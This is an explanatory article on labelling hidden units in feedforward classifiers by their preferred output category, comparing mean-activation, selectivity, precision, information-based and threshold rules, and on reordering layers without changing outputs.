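# Interpreting hidden units in feedforward networks by their preferred output categories

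## What does it mean for a hidden unit to prefer an output category?

A feedforward classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs or scanned digits, into a fixed set of output categories. It passes each input, as numbers, through a series of layers in one direction and produces one score per category. The layers between the input and output consist of hidden units, each of which computes a single number. Nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit should represent, and a trained network may have a few dozen of them or many millions, in no useful order.

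A hidden unit's preferred category is the output category for which the unit is most active. One way to interpret a feedforward network is to label each hidden unit with its preferred category and redraw every layer so that units with the same label are grouped together. Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019) set out this procedure most fully in *Coloring the Black Box*.

The vocabulary comes from neuroscience. Physiologists record from single neurons in the visual cortex and describe each one by its tuning (how its firing varies with what the animal sees) and its preferred stimulus (whatever makes it fire most). Perhaps the most famous example, according to Barrett, Morcos and Macke's *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), is Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 report that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to edges in a particular place.

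### A network for handwritten digits

The usual teaching case is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since 1994. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey and shows one digit from 0 to 9, so a classifier for MNIST has ten output categories. The digits were written by US Census Bureau employees and high school students. Yadav and Bottou (2019) recount in *Cold Case* that the makers of the collection shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, centred it in the frame, and released 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that most researchers now consider MNIST too easy, because the best models fail only on a handful of odd test images. This ease helps when looking inside a network, because the network can be small and anyone can check what a 3 looks like.

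An MNIST image reaches the network as a list of 784 brightness values, here called x. The first hidden layer turns that list into another list, h:

h = φ(Wx + b)

W is a table of weights with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each pixel. Each unit also has a bias, a constant from the list b. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies each pixel by the matching weight in the unit's row, adds up the products and the bias, and applies the activation function φ to the sum.

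Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy layer with three inputs, three units and no biases. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One unit has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Another has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, and its sum is −3.018. What happens to that negative number depends on φ. Feucht and Bau use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative sums with zero:

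ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

So 0.666 passes through unchanged and −3.018 becomes 0. The exponential linear unit, or ELU, which Clevert, Unterthiner and Hochreiter (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Deep Network Learning by Exponential Linear Units (ELUs)*, introduced, treats positive sums in the same way but lets negative ones through in a compressed form:

ELU(z) = z if z > 0, and α(eᶻ − 1) otherwise

With α set to 1, ELU turns the sum of −3.018 into about −0.95. The activation never drops below −α, however negative the sum gets. Clevert and colleagues wanted negative values because ReLU activations always average above zero, which pushes the next layer's inputs in one direction and slows learning. The choice also affects how the units can be interpreted, because an ELU unit that is "off" still sends a negative number forward, whereas a ReLU unit at zero passes nothing on.

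Each further layer repeats the same operation, taking the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The last layer has ten units, one per digit, and their activations are the output scores. The network's answer is the digit with the highest score. These ten output units have a fixed meaning because training pushes the score for "3" up whenever the image shows a 3. Hidden units have no such target, and training changes their weights only to improve the output scores.

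The network in 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, has two hidden layers of 16 units and 13,002 weights and biases, and it classifies about 96% of new images correctly. Pardo and colleagues used twelve hidden layers of 200 ELU units each and reached 96.57% on the test set. That 32 hidden units can do roughly as well as 2,400 is a reason to be cautious about assigning each of the 2,400 a separate role.

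### Why a unit's position means nothing

The numbering of hidden units is arbitrary, so unit 17 in a layer of 200 is no more related to unit 18 than to unit 140. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every output score unchanged, because the next layer adds up the units' contributions and the order of terms doesn't affect a sum. All 200! possible orders of the layer therefore give the same classifier.

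The order is random because training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on some of the training images. The random start is necessary. Pardo and colleagues point out that if every weight began at zero, the gradient (the signal for which way to change each weight) would also be zero, and no error could travel back to the hidden layers. The drawback, in their words, is that "the method assigns a random role to each unit".

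Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, made this precise. If the starting weights within each layer are drawn independently from the same distribution, every ordering of the units in a given trained network is equally probable. This is because gradient descent, the standard training method, treats all positions in a layer alike, so shuffling the units before training shuffles the trained network in the same way. Laurent and colleagues add that the argument extends to Adam, the variant of gradient descent that Pardo's group used to train its digit classifier.

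Two equally good networks can therefore look unrelated when drawn side by side. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks of the same design to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, each from a different random start. Their accuracies ranged only from 58.65% to 58.84%. To compare two networks, the researchers recorded every unit's activations over the same images, computed the correlation between each unit in one network and each unit in the other, and looked for the renumbering that made the pairs match best. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1. Even when the researchers matched each unit to its closest counterpart, allowing several units to share the same one, the poorest matches had correlations of only about 0.3.

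Much of the difference between two networks with different random starts is only in how their hidden units are numbered, and renumbering the units removes it. But the random start also affects what the units compute, and some units in one network have no single counterpart in the other, which renumbering can't fix. Researchers still align units in this way. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes matching hidden units across random starts by their incoming and outgoing weights before comparing the networks, in layers of 256 and 1,024 units.

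### Mean activation and preferred category

If position carries no information, a unit's weights are another place to look for its role, but they can be hard to interpret. In the first hidden layer, a unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be drawn as a picture. 3Blue1Brown drew these pictures for the small digit network, hoping to see short edges that later layers could assemble into loops and strokes, but the pictures showed loose blobs and looked almost random. Weights in deeper layers can't be drawn this way because they connect to other hidden units instead of pixels.

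The alternative is to show the network many images and write down what the unit does. MNIST supplies the correct digit for every image, so the obvious way to organise the record is by digit. For a unit u and a category k with Nₖ images, the mean activation is

μᵤ(k) = (1/Nₖ) × the sum of u's activations over all images of category k

and the preferred category of u is the k with the largest μᵤ(k). Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, call the first quantity "class-conditional mean activity" and compute it on test images. *Representations learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (2022) gives the steps for a digit network with 256 hidden units: collect each unit's activations in ten lists, one per digit, then average each list. The result is a table of 256 rows and ten columns, and a unit's preferred category is the column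 with the largest entry in its row.

The same average works beyond small digit networks. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Researchers usually treat the map as one unit and average over the grid before taking the class average, as *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) does. *Feature contamination* (2024) applies class averages to CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions. Pardo and colleagues estimate the average indirectly, through a second network, but they also label each unit with the category for which its expected activation is highest.

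Take an invented ReLU unit in a digit network, with these ten means:

| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The largest mean is 1.9, so the unit's preferred category is 3. But anyone who looks at the whole row will probably guess that the unit responds to the lower-right curve that 3, 5 and 8 share. The label omits this, a loss that Pardo and colleagues openly accept because a unit with several purposes at least gets the label of the most significant one.

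Unless there is a tie for the highest mean, every unit has a preferred category under this definition, even if its means are 0.51 for one digit and 0.50 for the other nine. Researchers therefore often also report a selectivity index, which measures how far the highest mean is above the rest. An ELU unit can also have a preferred category for which it is hardly active in the ordinary sense. If its mean is −0.7 for fours and −0.9 for every other digit, its preferred category is 4, although its activation for a typical 4 is well below zero.

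### What "prefers" can mean

"This unit prefers threes" is a natural way to report the table above. It is also a loose one, because a reader can take it for any of these claims:

- The unit is most active for threes.
- The unit tells threes apart from other digits.
- The network uses the unit to recognise threes.

The table shows only that the unit is most active, on average, for threes. How well it distinguishes threes from other digits depends on how much its activation varies from image to image around those averages. Suppose that the test set has 1,000 images of each digit, and that the unit's activation exceeds 1.5 for 600 of the threes, 450 of the fives, 380 of the eights and 70 images of other digits. With 1.5 as the threshold, the unit would be a poor detector of threes, because it would miss 400 of them and 900 of the 1,500 images above the threshold would be other digits.

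A unit's activation can also identify a category that the unit isn't labeled with. If a ReLU unit stays at zero for every 3 and is clearly positive for every other digit, its activation identifies 3s perfectly, but 3 is the only label it can never get.

A unit's activations alone don't show whether the network uses it, because that depends on what happens after the activation. If the unit with the ten means above feeds straight into the output scores, its contribution to the score for "3" is its activation times the weight that connects it to that output. If that weight is zero, the unit has no effect on the score for "3", however active it is. If the weights to "3", "5" and "8" are equal and positive, the unit raises all three scores by the same amount, which helps the network rule out a 1 or a 4 but doesn't help it choose among 3, 5 and 8. Other units may also carry the same information,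 in which case switching this one off may change very little. Mean activations don't reveal these effects, so one has to look at the outgoing weights, or intervene on the unit and measure how the scores change.

Much of the research on category preferences tests whether a unit that is most active for a category also distinguishes it from other categories, or whether the network uses the unit to recognize that category. Some of the best-known results are discouraging. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) found that the most selective units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, failed to respond to many members of their category, responded to many non-members, or both. Morcos and colleagues switched off single units in an MNIST network and found almost no relation between a unit's selectivity and how much switching it off harmed performance. Leavitt and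 Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks to have less selective units and saw accuracy rise in one of them.

The stronger reading holds, at least in part, for some units. Feucht and Bau describe a unit that responds to snow in a network that classifies scenes. When researchers switched the unit off, accuracy on the category "ski resort" fell by 9 to 10%.

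## How is a unit assigned to a category?

Researchers use several rules to assign a hidden unit to a category, and different rules can give the same unit different labels. The usual rule picks the category with the highest mean activation. Other rules use only the few inputs that activate the unit most, or the activation threshold that best separates one category from the rest. The selectivity index and mutual information measure how strong a unit's preference is, but they don't pick a category. All of these methods use the unit's activations, but researchers can also label a unit by its outgoing weights.

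### Highest mean activation

In symbols, the usual rule is

label(u) = arg max over k of μᵤ(k)

where μᵤ(k) is the mean activation of unit u for category k, and "arg max" means the category at which the mean is highest. Here is the rule applied to six invented units in a network with three output categories. The last column holds the selectivity index, which has its own section below.

| Unit | Mean for A | Mean for B | Mean for C | Label | Selectivity index |
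|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 | B | 0.85 |
| u2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | A | 0.29 |
| u3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | C | 0.92 |
| u4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | C | 0.08 |
| u5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | A | 0.82 |
| u6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | B | 0.33 |

Units u3 and u4 are both labeled C, so they look the same in a drawing that shows only the labels. But u3 is almost inactive unless the input belongs to C, while u4 is about equally active for all categories and is labeled C only because its activity is 0.1 higher for C than for the next category.

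A lead that small may not hold in a second sample of images. Suppose u4's activation has a standard deviation of 1 within each category, and each mean comes from 100 images. The standard error of each mean is then 0.1, and that of the difference between two means is about 0.14. Another 100 images per category could easily change u4's label to A or B. With 10,000 images per category, the label would be stable but no more informative.

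The label also doesn't reflect how much a unit's activation varies within each category. A unit with an activation of 1.2 for every C has the same mean for C as a unit with an activation of 12 for a tenth of the Cs and zero for the rest.

Dead units need separate treatment. These are ReLU units that output zero for every image, so their mean activation is zero for every category and they have no preferred one. But common arg max functions return the first of several tied entries, so in a digit network every dead unit would get the label 0.

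The highest-mean rule has the advantage that a unit's label doesn't depend on the unit's scale or zero point, which are both arbitrary. In a ReLU network, one can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output score. This doubles all the unit's means. One can also add 1 to the unit's activation for every image and cancel the effect in the next layer's biases. This raises all the means by 1. In both cases, the same category still has the highest mean, so the label stays the same.

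### Precision over the most activating inputs

The mean covers every image in a category, but in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) looked only at the 60 images that activated each unit most. They studied two convolutional networks of the same design, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and streets. They cut each image down to the region responsible for the unit's activation. To find the size of that region, they made about 5,000 copies of each image, covered a different small patch in each copy, and recorded how the activation changed.

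Crowd workers looked at 60 cropped images for each unit, wrote down what the images had in common, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines", and marked the ones that didn't fit. The unit's precision was the percentage that did fit. To catch careless answers, each set included three images that the worker had to reject before submitting. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and Zhou and colleagues used only those units when they counted how many units responded to each kind of thing.

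The workers could write anything, so the label need not be an output category. A unit in the scene network might get the label "lamp", although the network has no output for lamps. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* adapted the measure to output categories by replacing the workers with the labels that come with the images:

precision(u, k) = (number of u's 60 most activating images that belong to k) / 60

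The unit's label is the category with the highest precision. If 45 of the 60 images show tiger sharks, the unit is a tiger shark unit with a precision of 0.75.

This measure uses only the top 60 images. The AlexNet analysis in that study drew on 721,536 images, so the top 60 are about one in 12,000. An average category had about 720 images. Even when precision is 1, the top 60 include only about 8% of an average category, and the unit might not respond at all to the other 92%.

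Precision and the highest mean can also give different labels. For example, a unit might be tested on 1,000 images of A and 1,000 of B. Its activation is 1 for every image of A, 5 for 60 images of B, and 0 for the other 940. The mean is 1 for A and 0.3 for B, so the highest-mean label is A. But the top 60 images are all Bs, so the precision label is B, with a perfect score. A single label can't describe both the unit's typical response, which favours A, and its extreme responses, which favour B.

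Precision depends only on how the images rank, so it stays the same under rescaling, shifting, or any other change that keeps them in the same order.

### The selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted their selectivity index from similar indices in neuroscience. It compares the highest category mean with the average of the other category means:

selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

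For u1 in the table, μmax is 1.8 and μrest is (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15, so the index is 1.65 / 1.95 = 0.85. If activations are never negative, as with ReLU, the index ranges from 0 for a unit with the same mean for every category to 1 for a unit that is active for only one category. It measures how selective a unit is for the category with its highest mean. Units u3 and u4 are both labeled C, but u3 scores 0.92 and u4 scores 0.08.

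Because the index averages the other categories together, it can be high even when the unit responds almost as strongly to a second category. In u2, u4 and u6, the preferred category leads the next one by the same 0.1, yet their indices are 0.29, 0.08 and 0.33. Unit u6 barely distinguishes B from C, and its index is higher than u4's only because it responds little to A. The problem grows with the number of categories. In a network with 1,000 categories, a unit could have a mean of 1.01 for one breed of dog, 1 for nine other breeds and 0 for everything else. Its index would be 0.98, although the unit would be almost useless for telling the ten breeds apart.

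Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit can get a low index even if it carries a little information about every category. Like the category label, the index uses only a unit's mean activation for each category, so it doesn't account for the spread within each one.

Rescaling a unit's activations doesn't change its index, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Adding a constant to the activations does change the index, even though the classifier gives exactly the same answers once the next layer's biases are adjusted to match. For example, adding 1 to every activation of u1 raises its means to 1.2, 2.8 and 1.1 and lowers its index from 0.85 to 0.42.

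Negative mean activations are a bigger problem for the index. The ELU unit described earlier, with a mean of −0.7 for fours and −0.9 for every other digit, has an index of 0.2 / −1.6 = −0.125. For an ELU unit whose highest mean is 0.5, the index is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 if the other means average −0.4. If they average −0.5, the formula divides by zero, and at −0.6 the index is −11. Pardo and colleagues used ELU units throughout, so the index can't be used to grade their labels without modification.

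Adding 1 to every activation would make them all non-negative, as long as ELU's α is 1. The unit with means of −0.7 and −0.9 would then score 0.5. But adding 2 would give it a score of 0.08, and there is no basis in the network for choosing one constant over the other. The formula is also undefined for a dead ReLU unit, because it gives 0 divided by 0. Morcos and colleagues gave such units a score of 0.

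### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation tells an observer about the category, whichever categories the unit responds to. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, define it for a single unit as

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

Y is the category of the input, and T is a simplified version of the unit's activation. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(T) is the uncertainty about the activation before one knows the category, and H(T | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after. The measure is symmetric, so it also gives how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the category.

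Activations are continuous, but the formula requires probabilities that can be estimated by counting, so Amjad and colleagues sorted activations into two bins. For ReLU units, they put the boundary at 0, so T records only whether the unit is on or off. For sigmoid units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, they put it at 0.5. They counted how often each bin occurred with each category. Using more bins generally made little difference to their results.

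Ranking units by how much information they carry about the category is the wrong way to find units that belong to one category. In a digit network where all ten digits are equally common, a unit that is on for every 3 and off for everything else carries 0.47 bits of information about the digit. A unit that is on for five of the digits and off for the other five carries 1 bit. The second unit carries more because it always narrows ten candidates to five, whereas nine times out of ten the first only rules out a 3.

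Amjad and colleagues noticed that mutual information can undervalue such specialists, especially when there are many categories. They proposed a second measure, Kullback–Leibler selectivity:

max over k of D( P(T | Y = k) ‖ P(T) )

Here P(T) is how often the unit is on or off across all images, P(T | Y = k) is how often it is on or off across images of category k, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The 3 unit now scores 3.32 bits and the half-and-half unit 1 bit, so their order is reversed.

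The category that gives the maximum could serve as a label, but it wouldn't always match the preferred category. The ReLU unit in the previous section is silent only for 3s, so Kullback–Leibler selectivity picks out 3, but the highest-mean rule would never choose that category. Mutual information doesn't pick out a category.

Sorting activations into two bins also discards their strength. Suppose a ReLU unit's activation is 5 for every image of a 3 and 0.1 for every other digit. With the boundary at 0, the unit counts as on for every image, so its mutual information with the category is zero. With the boundary at 1, it would count as on for every 3 and off for every other digit.

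### The best threshold

One can also choose the boundary to suit the unit. For every category k and every threshold t, this rule computes

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the share of k's images with an activation above t, and specificity is the share of all other images with an activation at or below t. The unit's label is the category from the category-threshold pair with the highest informedness. An informedness of 1 means that the threshold perfectly separates the category's images from all others, while 0 means that the same share of both groups is above the threshold.

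At a threshold of 1.5, the digit unit from the previous section has a recall of 0.6 for the threes. Its activation also exceeds the threshold for 900 of the 9,000 other images, so its specificity is 0.9 and its informedness is 0.5. At the same threshold, its informedness is 0.33 for the fives and 0.26 for the eights. A full search would repeat this calculation at every other threshold before assigning a label.

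Informedness accounts for the misses and false alarms that the means leave out, and like precision it depends only on how the images rank. It does not account for how rare a category is, so it can be high even when most of the images above the threshold are false alarms. In a balanced set of 1,000 categories, a unit with a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0.99 has an informedness of 0.99. But each category has 999 times as many non-members as members, so the 1% of non-members above the threshold outnumber the members by about ten to one, and about 91% of the images above the threshold are false alarms.

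*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* uses a stricter measure, recall at perfect precision, which is the share of a category's images that activate the unit more than any image from any other category does. If the share is 100%, the unit is called "localist". The study found that precision and the selectivity index made units in AlexNet look far more selective than measures based on misses and false alarms did.

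### Labels by way of an autoencoder

Pardo and colleagues take a longer route to each unit's expected activation for a category. They start from its definition as an integral:

E[h | k] = ∫ h f(h | k) dh

Here h is the list of all hidden activations in the network, and f(h | k) is the probability density of h when the input belongs to category k. Pardo and colleagues' digit classifier has 2,400 hidden units, so the integral runs over 2,400 dimensions. Dividing each unit's range into ten steps would produce a grid with 10²⁴⁰⁰ cells. They call the integral intractable when the activations have no upper limit, as with ELU, or when the density is hard to estimate.

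They avoid it with an autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer called the bottleneck. The steps are:

1. Run the training images through the classifier, and for each image join the activations of all the hidden layers into one list of 2,400 numbers.
2. Train the autoencoder on these lists. Its encoder has three layers of 200 units and reduces each list to two numbers, z. Its decoder, with three more layers of 200 units, turns z back into an estimate of the 2,400 activations.
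3. Find the average bottleneck point for each digit. To do this, estimate how densely the digit's images fill each part of the bottleneck, lay a grid over it, and add up the grid points weighted by their density: E[z | k] ≈ Σ z f(z | k) (Δz)², where Δz is the grid spacing.
4. Decode that average point: E[h | k] ≈ decoder(E[z | k]).
5. Give each unit the digit for which its decoded value is highest: label(i) = arg max over k of E[hᵢ | k].

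The grid is manageable because the bottleneck has only two dimensions. Training also pushes the bottleneck points towards a standard normal distribution, so a square from −4 to 4 in each direction covers nearly all of them. A spacing of 0.1 divides this square into 6,400 cells.

The case for this detour is weak, because an expected value can be estimated without integrating over a grid, which is intractable here. The average of a unit's activations over a digit's images estimates the same quantity, and the estimate gets more accurate as the number of images grows. This average doesn't require the density f and can be computed separately for each unit. For 60,000 training images and 2,400 units, it takes 144 million additions, which a laptop can do in seconds. The activations are already available because the autoencoder computes them during training.

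The detour can also change the answer, because step 4 decodes an average point, whereas the expected activation is an average over individual images. A linear decoder would give the same result whether it decoded the average point or decoded each image's point and then averaged. This decoder is nonlinear, so the two results can differ.

Averaging the bottleneck values before decoding them can change a unit's label. Suppose the bottleneck has one number, z, and the decoder gives a certain unit the value z². Half of the images in category A have z = −1 and the other half have z = 1, while every image in category B has z = 0.5. The average decoded value is 1 for A and 0.25 for B, so the unit should get the label A. But the average z is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and these decode to 0 and 0.25, so the unit gets the label B.

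For a smooth decoder g with a one-number bottleneck, the gap is roughly

E[g(z)] − g(E[z]) ≈ ½ g″(m) Var(z)

where m is the category's average z and g″ is the curvature of the decoder at that point. The gap is small if the category forms a tight cluster, because the decoder is nearly straight over a short distance. It can be large if the category is spread out or splits into separate clusters, as might happen with sevens written with and without a crossbar. The average point may then lie where the category has hardly any images, possibly in the middle of another category.

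The autoencoder also adds error, because two numbers can't preserve everything about 2,400 activations. If a unit's activity depends on something the bottleneck loses, its decoded values may be almost the same for all ten digits, and a tiny difference will decide its label. Computing the plain averages as well and counting how many of the 2,400 labels differ would show how much any of this matters in practice. Pardo and colleagues also use the autoencoder to map the network's activity in two dimensions and to predict its errors, but labelling units doesn't require one.

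### Earlier uses of the rule

Labelling units by their responses after training is much older than the work on reordered classifiers. Teuvo Kohonen introduced the self-organising map, a network that arranges data on a grid, in 1981–82. Each unit stores a model, which is a list of numbers as long as an input. *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (Kohonen, 2013) describes how training finds the unit whose model is most similar to each input, then adjusts that model and its neighbours on the grid to match the input better. Similar models end up close together, so a unit's position carries information, unlike in a feedforward layer.

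Training a self-organising map doesn't use category labels. The units are labelled afterwards, in a step that Kohonen calls calibration. Each unit gets the most common category among the inputs for which it is the best match. When there are too few inputs to do this, the unit gets the majority category among the inputs nearest to its model, usually between half a dozen and a hundred. A new input takes the label of the unit that it matches best.

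This rule is a vote over the inputs for which a unit is the best match, so it can disagree with a rule based on means when some categories are more common than others. Suppose a unit is the best match for 30 of 100 images of a rare category and 50 of 1,000 images of a common one. The vote assigns the unit to the common category, although the unit is six times as likely to be the best match for an image from the rare category.

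The vote can also leave units without a label. Van Heerden (2024), in *Neuron Labeling for Self-Organizing Maps Using a Novel Example-Centric Algorithm*, trained a map on measurements of three species of iris and found that 38.8% of its units weren't the best match for any flower. Giving each unit the category of its single nearest example labels the whole map, but van Heerden reports that these labels tend to be less accurate, because the nearest example may still be far from the unit. He proposes voting first and using the nearest example only for units the vote leaves unlabeled.

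*Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (Diehl and Cook, 2015) uses the highest-mean rule itself. The network consists of spiking units, which send brief pulses instead of continuous values. Whenever a unit fires, it triggers a partner that suppresses all the other units, so the units compete to respond to each image. A unit's weights change according to the timing of the pulses it receives and sends, without any information about the correct digit. This competition leads each unit to respond to a typical written form of a digit.

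After training the network, Diehl and Cook froze its weights, showed it the MNIST training set once, and labeled each unit with the digit for which its average response was highest. To classify a new image, they averaged the firing rates of all the units with the same label and chose the digit whose group had the highest average. The network has no trained output layer, so its classifications depend entirely on these labeled groups. Accuracy on the test images was 82.9% with 100 units, 87.0% with 400, 91.9% with 1,600 and 95.0% with 6,400.

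This is good evidence that highest-mean labels can carry information about a unit, but the network was built to favour them. Its units compete, and each unit's firing threshold rises whenever it fires, which keeps any one unit from dominating. The threshold also matters for the vote, because a unit with very large activations could swamp its group's average, even though rescaling a unit doesn't change its label. An ordinary feedforward classifier has neither this competition nor these rising thresholds.

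Labelling units and then letting the labelled groups vote became routine for spiking networks. *Magnetic Tunnel Junction Based Long-Term Short-Term Stochastic Synapse* (2016) already describes this as a common way to evaluate single-layer networks. *SpiLinC* (2018) gives each unit one label for digit recognition but two for speech recognition, so that a strong second preference isn't lost. *Orientation detection for self-calibrating neuromorphic systems* (2026) still labels each unit by its maximum response and lets the groups vote, but notes that the vote can fail when all groups are silent or about equally active.

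## How is a layer reordered, and what changes when it is?

Reordering a layer means renumbering its hidden units so that units with the same preferred category are next to each other. The weights have to move with the units. The steps are:

1. Label every unit in the layer with its preferred category.
2. Sort the units by label, with the categories in any fixed order, such as 0 to 9.
3. Within each label, sort the units by selectivity index, highest first.
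4. Put the rows of the layer's weight table W and the entries of its bias list b in the new order.
5. Put the columns of the next layer's weight table in the same order.

Pardo and colleagues specify only the sort by label, which they apply to each hidden layer separately. Step 3 is an optional addition that moves the units with the weakest preferences to the end of each block. In an ELU network, where the selectivity index fails, informedness could replace it. Dead units belong in their own block. Anyone who only wants a picture can stop after step 3 and rearrange the drawing, since steps 4 and 5 are for producing a working network.

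### Why the outputs stay the same

Suppose a layer computes h = φ(Wx + b), and the next layer computes the sums s = Vh + c from it. Let P be a permutation matrix, a table of zeros with a single 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying a list by P puts its entries in a new order, PW has the rows of W in that order, and VPᵀ has the columns of V in that order. Pᵀ undoes P, so PᵀP is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. After reordering, the layer computes

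h′ = φ(PWx + Pb) = φ(P(Wx + b)) = Pφ(Wx + b) = Ph

and the next layer computes

s′ = VPᵀh′ + c = VPᵀPh + c = Vh + c = s

P can move outside φ because φ acts on each entry separately. ReLU and ELU both do this, so applying the function before or after rearranging the entries gives the same result. The next layer receives the same sums as before, so everything after it is also unchanged. One can therefore sort the hidden layers one at a time without changing the output scores. On a computer, the scores may differ in their last decimal places because it rounds as it adds, and the additions now come in a different order.

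In a convolutional network, step 4 moves whole filters and step 5 moves the matching slices of the next layer's filters. Skip connections add one layer's activations to a later layer's, unit by unit, so the two layers must share the same order and can't each be sorted by their own labels.

Reordering a layer adds no information about the network. Every unit keeps the same activations, label and effect on the output, so the classifier makes the same mistakes. Reordering only helps a person see structure that was already there, much as sorting a spreadsheet by one column can reveal a pattern.

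### The six units in order

Sorting the six invented units from the previous section by label and then by selectivity gives this table, with each unit's highest mean in bold:

| Unit | Mean for A | Mean for B | Mean for C | Label | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u5 | **1.5** | 0.1 | 0.2 | A | 0.82 |
| u2 | **1.0** | 0.9 | 0.2 | A | 0.29 |
| u1 | 0.2 | **1.8** | 0.1 | B | 0.85 |
| u6 | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.7 | B | 0.33 |
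| u3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | **1.2** | C | 0.92 |
| u4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.7** | C | 0.08 |

The highest means now form a staircase from the top left to the bottom right. Sorting always produces this shape, even with random numbers, so the informative values are those off the staircase. For u3, these values are close to zero, while u4 has 0.6 in both of the other columns.

The apparent gradual transition between categories in the table is a coincidence. Unit u2 has a high mean for B and is right above the B units, and u6 has a high mean for C and is right above the C units. But if u2's mean of 0.9 were for C instead of B, its selectivity index and place in the table would be the same. The order of the categories is also arbitrary. In a digit network, the block for 3 is next to the block for 4 because the digits are in counting order, although a 3 looks more like an 8.

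### Colouring units by their means

Pardo and colleagues also give each unit a colour that depends on all of its category means. They call this an "artificial brainbow", after a technique that makes neurons in brain tissue glow in many different colours. Each category k gets a colour cₖ, written as amounts of red, green and blue, and the unit's colour is a mixture:

colour(u) = (1/K) × the sum over k of cₖ μᵤ(k)

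K is the number of categories. (The printed formula gives the colour the unit's index instead of the category's. This must be a misprint, because the category colours would then never mix.)

If A is red, B is green and C is blue, the amounts of red, green and blue in a unit's colour are its three means divided by 3. Unit u3 gets 0, 0.03 and 0.40, which is blue. Unit u4 gets 0.20, 0.20 and 0.23, which is a dark grey, so readers can tell it from u3 by colour even though the two share a label. Unit u2 gets 0.33, 0.30 and 0.07, which is a dark yellow, because it responds almost as strongly to B as to A.

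With more than three categories, the mixture loses information because it reduces all the means to three numbers. Suppose a fourth category, D, is yellow, which on a screen is equal parts red and green. A unit with a mean of 1 for D and 0 for everything else gets the same colour as a unit with a mean of 1 for both A and B. With ten digits, many different rows of means share a colour. A grey unit may respond equally to all ten digits, or to only three whose colours mix to grey.

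The colour also depends on a unit's arbitrary scale, so rescaling a ReLU unit to double its means makes it twice as bright. An unselective unit turns grey only if the chosen colours average to grey. For ELU units, a negative mean subtracts a category's colour, and screens may be unable to show the result unless the values are rescaled first. The colours are useful for a first look at a layer, but these problems make them a poor substitute for the means.

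### Placing similar units side by side

An alternative is to keep each unit's whole row of means and place units with similar rows next to each other. Liu, Shi and colleagues did this in CNNVis, a program for inspecting image classifiers (*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2016). They developed it over twelve months with six deep learning researchers, some of whom were co-authors of the paper.

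Liu and colleagues added the reordering in response to these researchers' complaints. The first prototype showed a unit's activation by the size of its picture, which made it hard to compare how units respond to different categories. The replacement was a grid with one row per unit and one column per category, where the colour of each cell shows the mean activation. The researchers liked the overview but couldn't see which units formed groups, because similar rows were scattered across the grid.

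CNNVis first divides a layer's units into clusters with similar rows of means, using a standard clustering method. Within each cluster, it then looks for the order of units that maximises

sim(first, second) + sim(second, third) + … + sim(last but one, last)

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two rows of means. It is 1 if one row is a multiple of the other and 0 if the two units are active for entirely different categories. The columns stay in the same order everywhere so that users can compare clusters.

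If the six units above formed one cluster, the best order would be u5, u2, u1, u6, u4, u3, with a total of 3.88. Sorting by label swaps u3 and u4, which lowers the total to 3.72. It puts u4 last because u4 has the weakest preference for C, but u4's row is more similar to u6's (0.88) than u3's is (0.72).

Six units have only 720 possible orders, but the number grows quickly with more units. CNNVis uses the Held–Karp algorithm, which finds the best order without trying them all but still takes time proportional to 2ⁿn² for n units. The value of 2ⁿn² is about 420 million for 20 units and nearly 2 quadrillion for 40. For large clusters, CNNVis splits the units into smaller groups, uses Held–Karp to help order them and merges the results, so the final order may not be the best.

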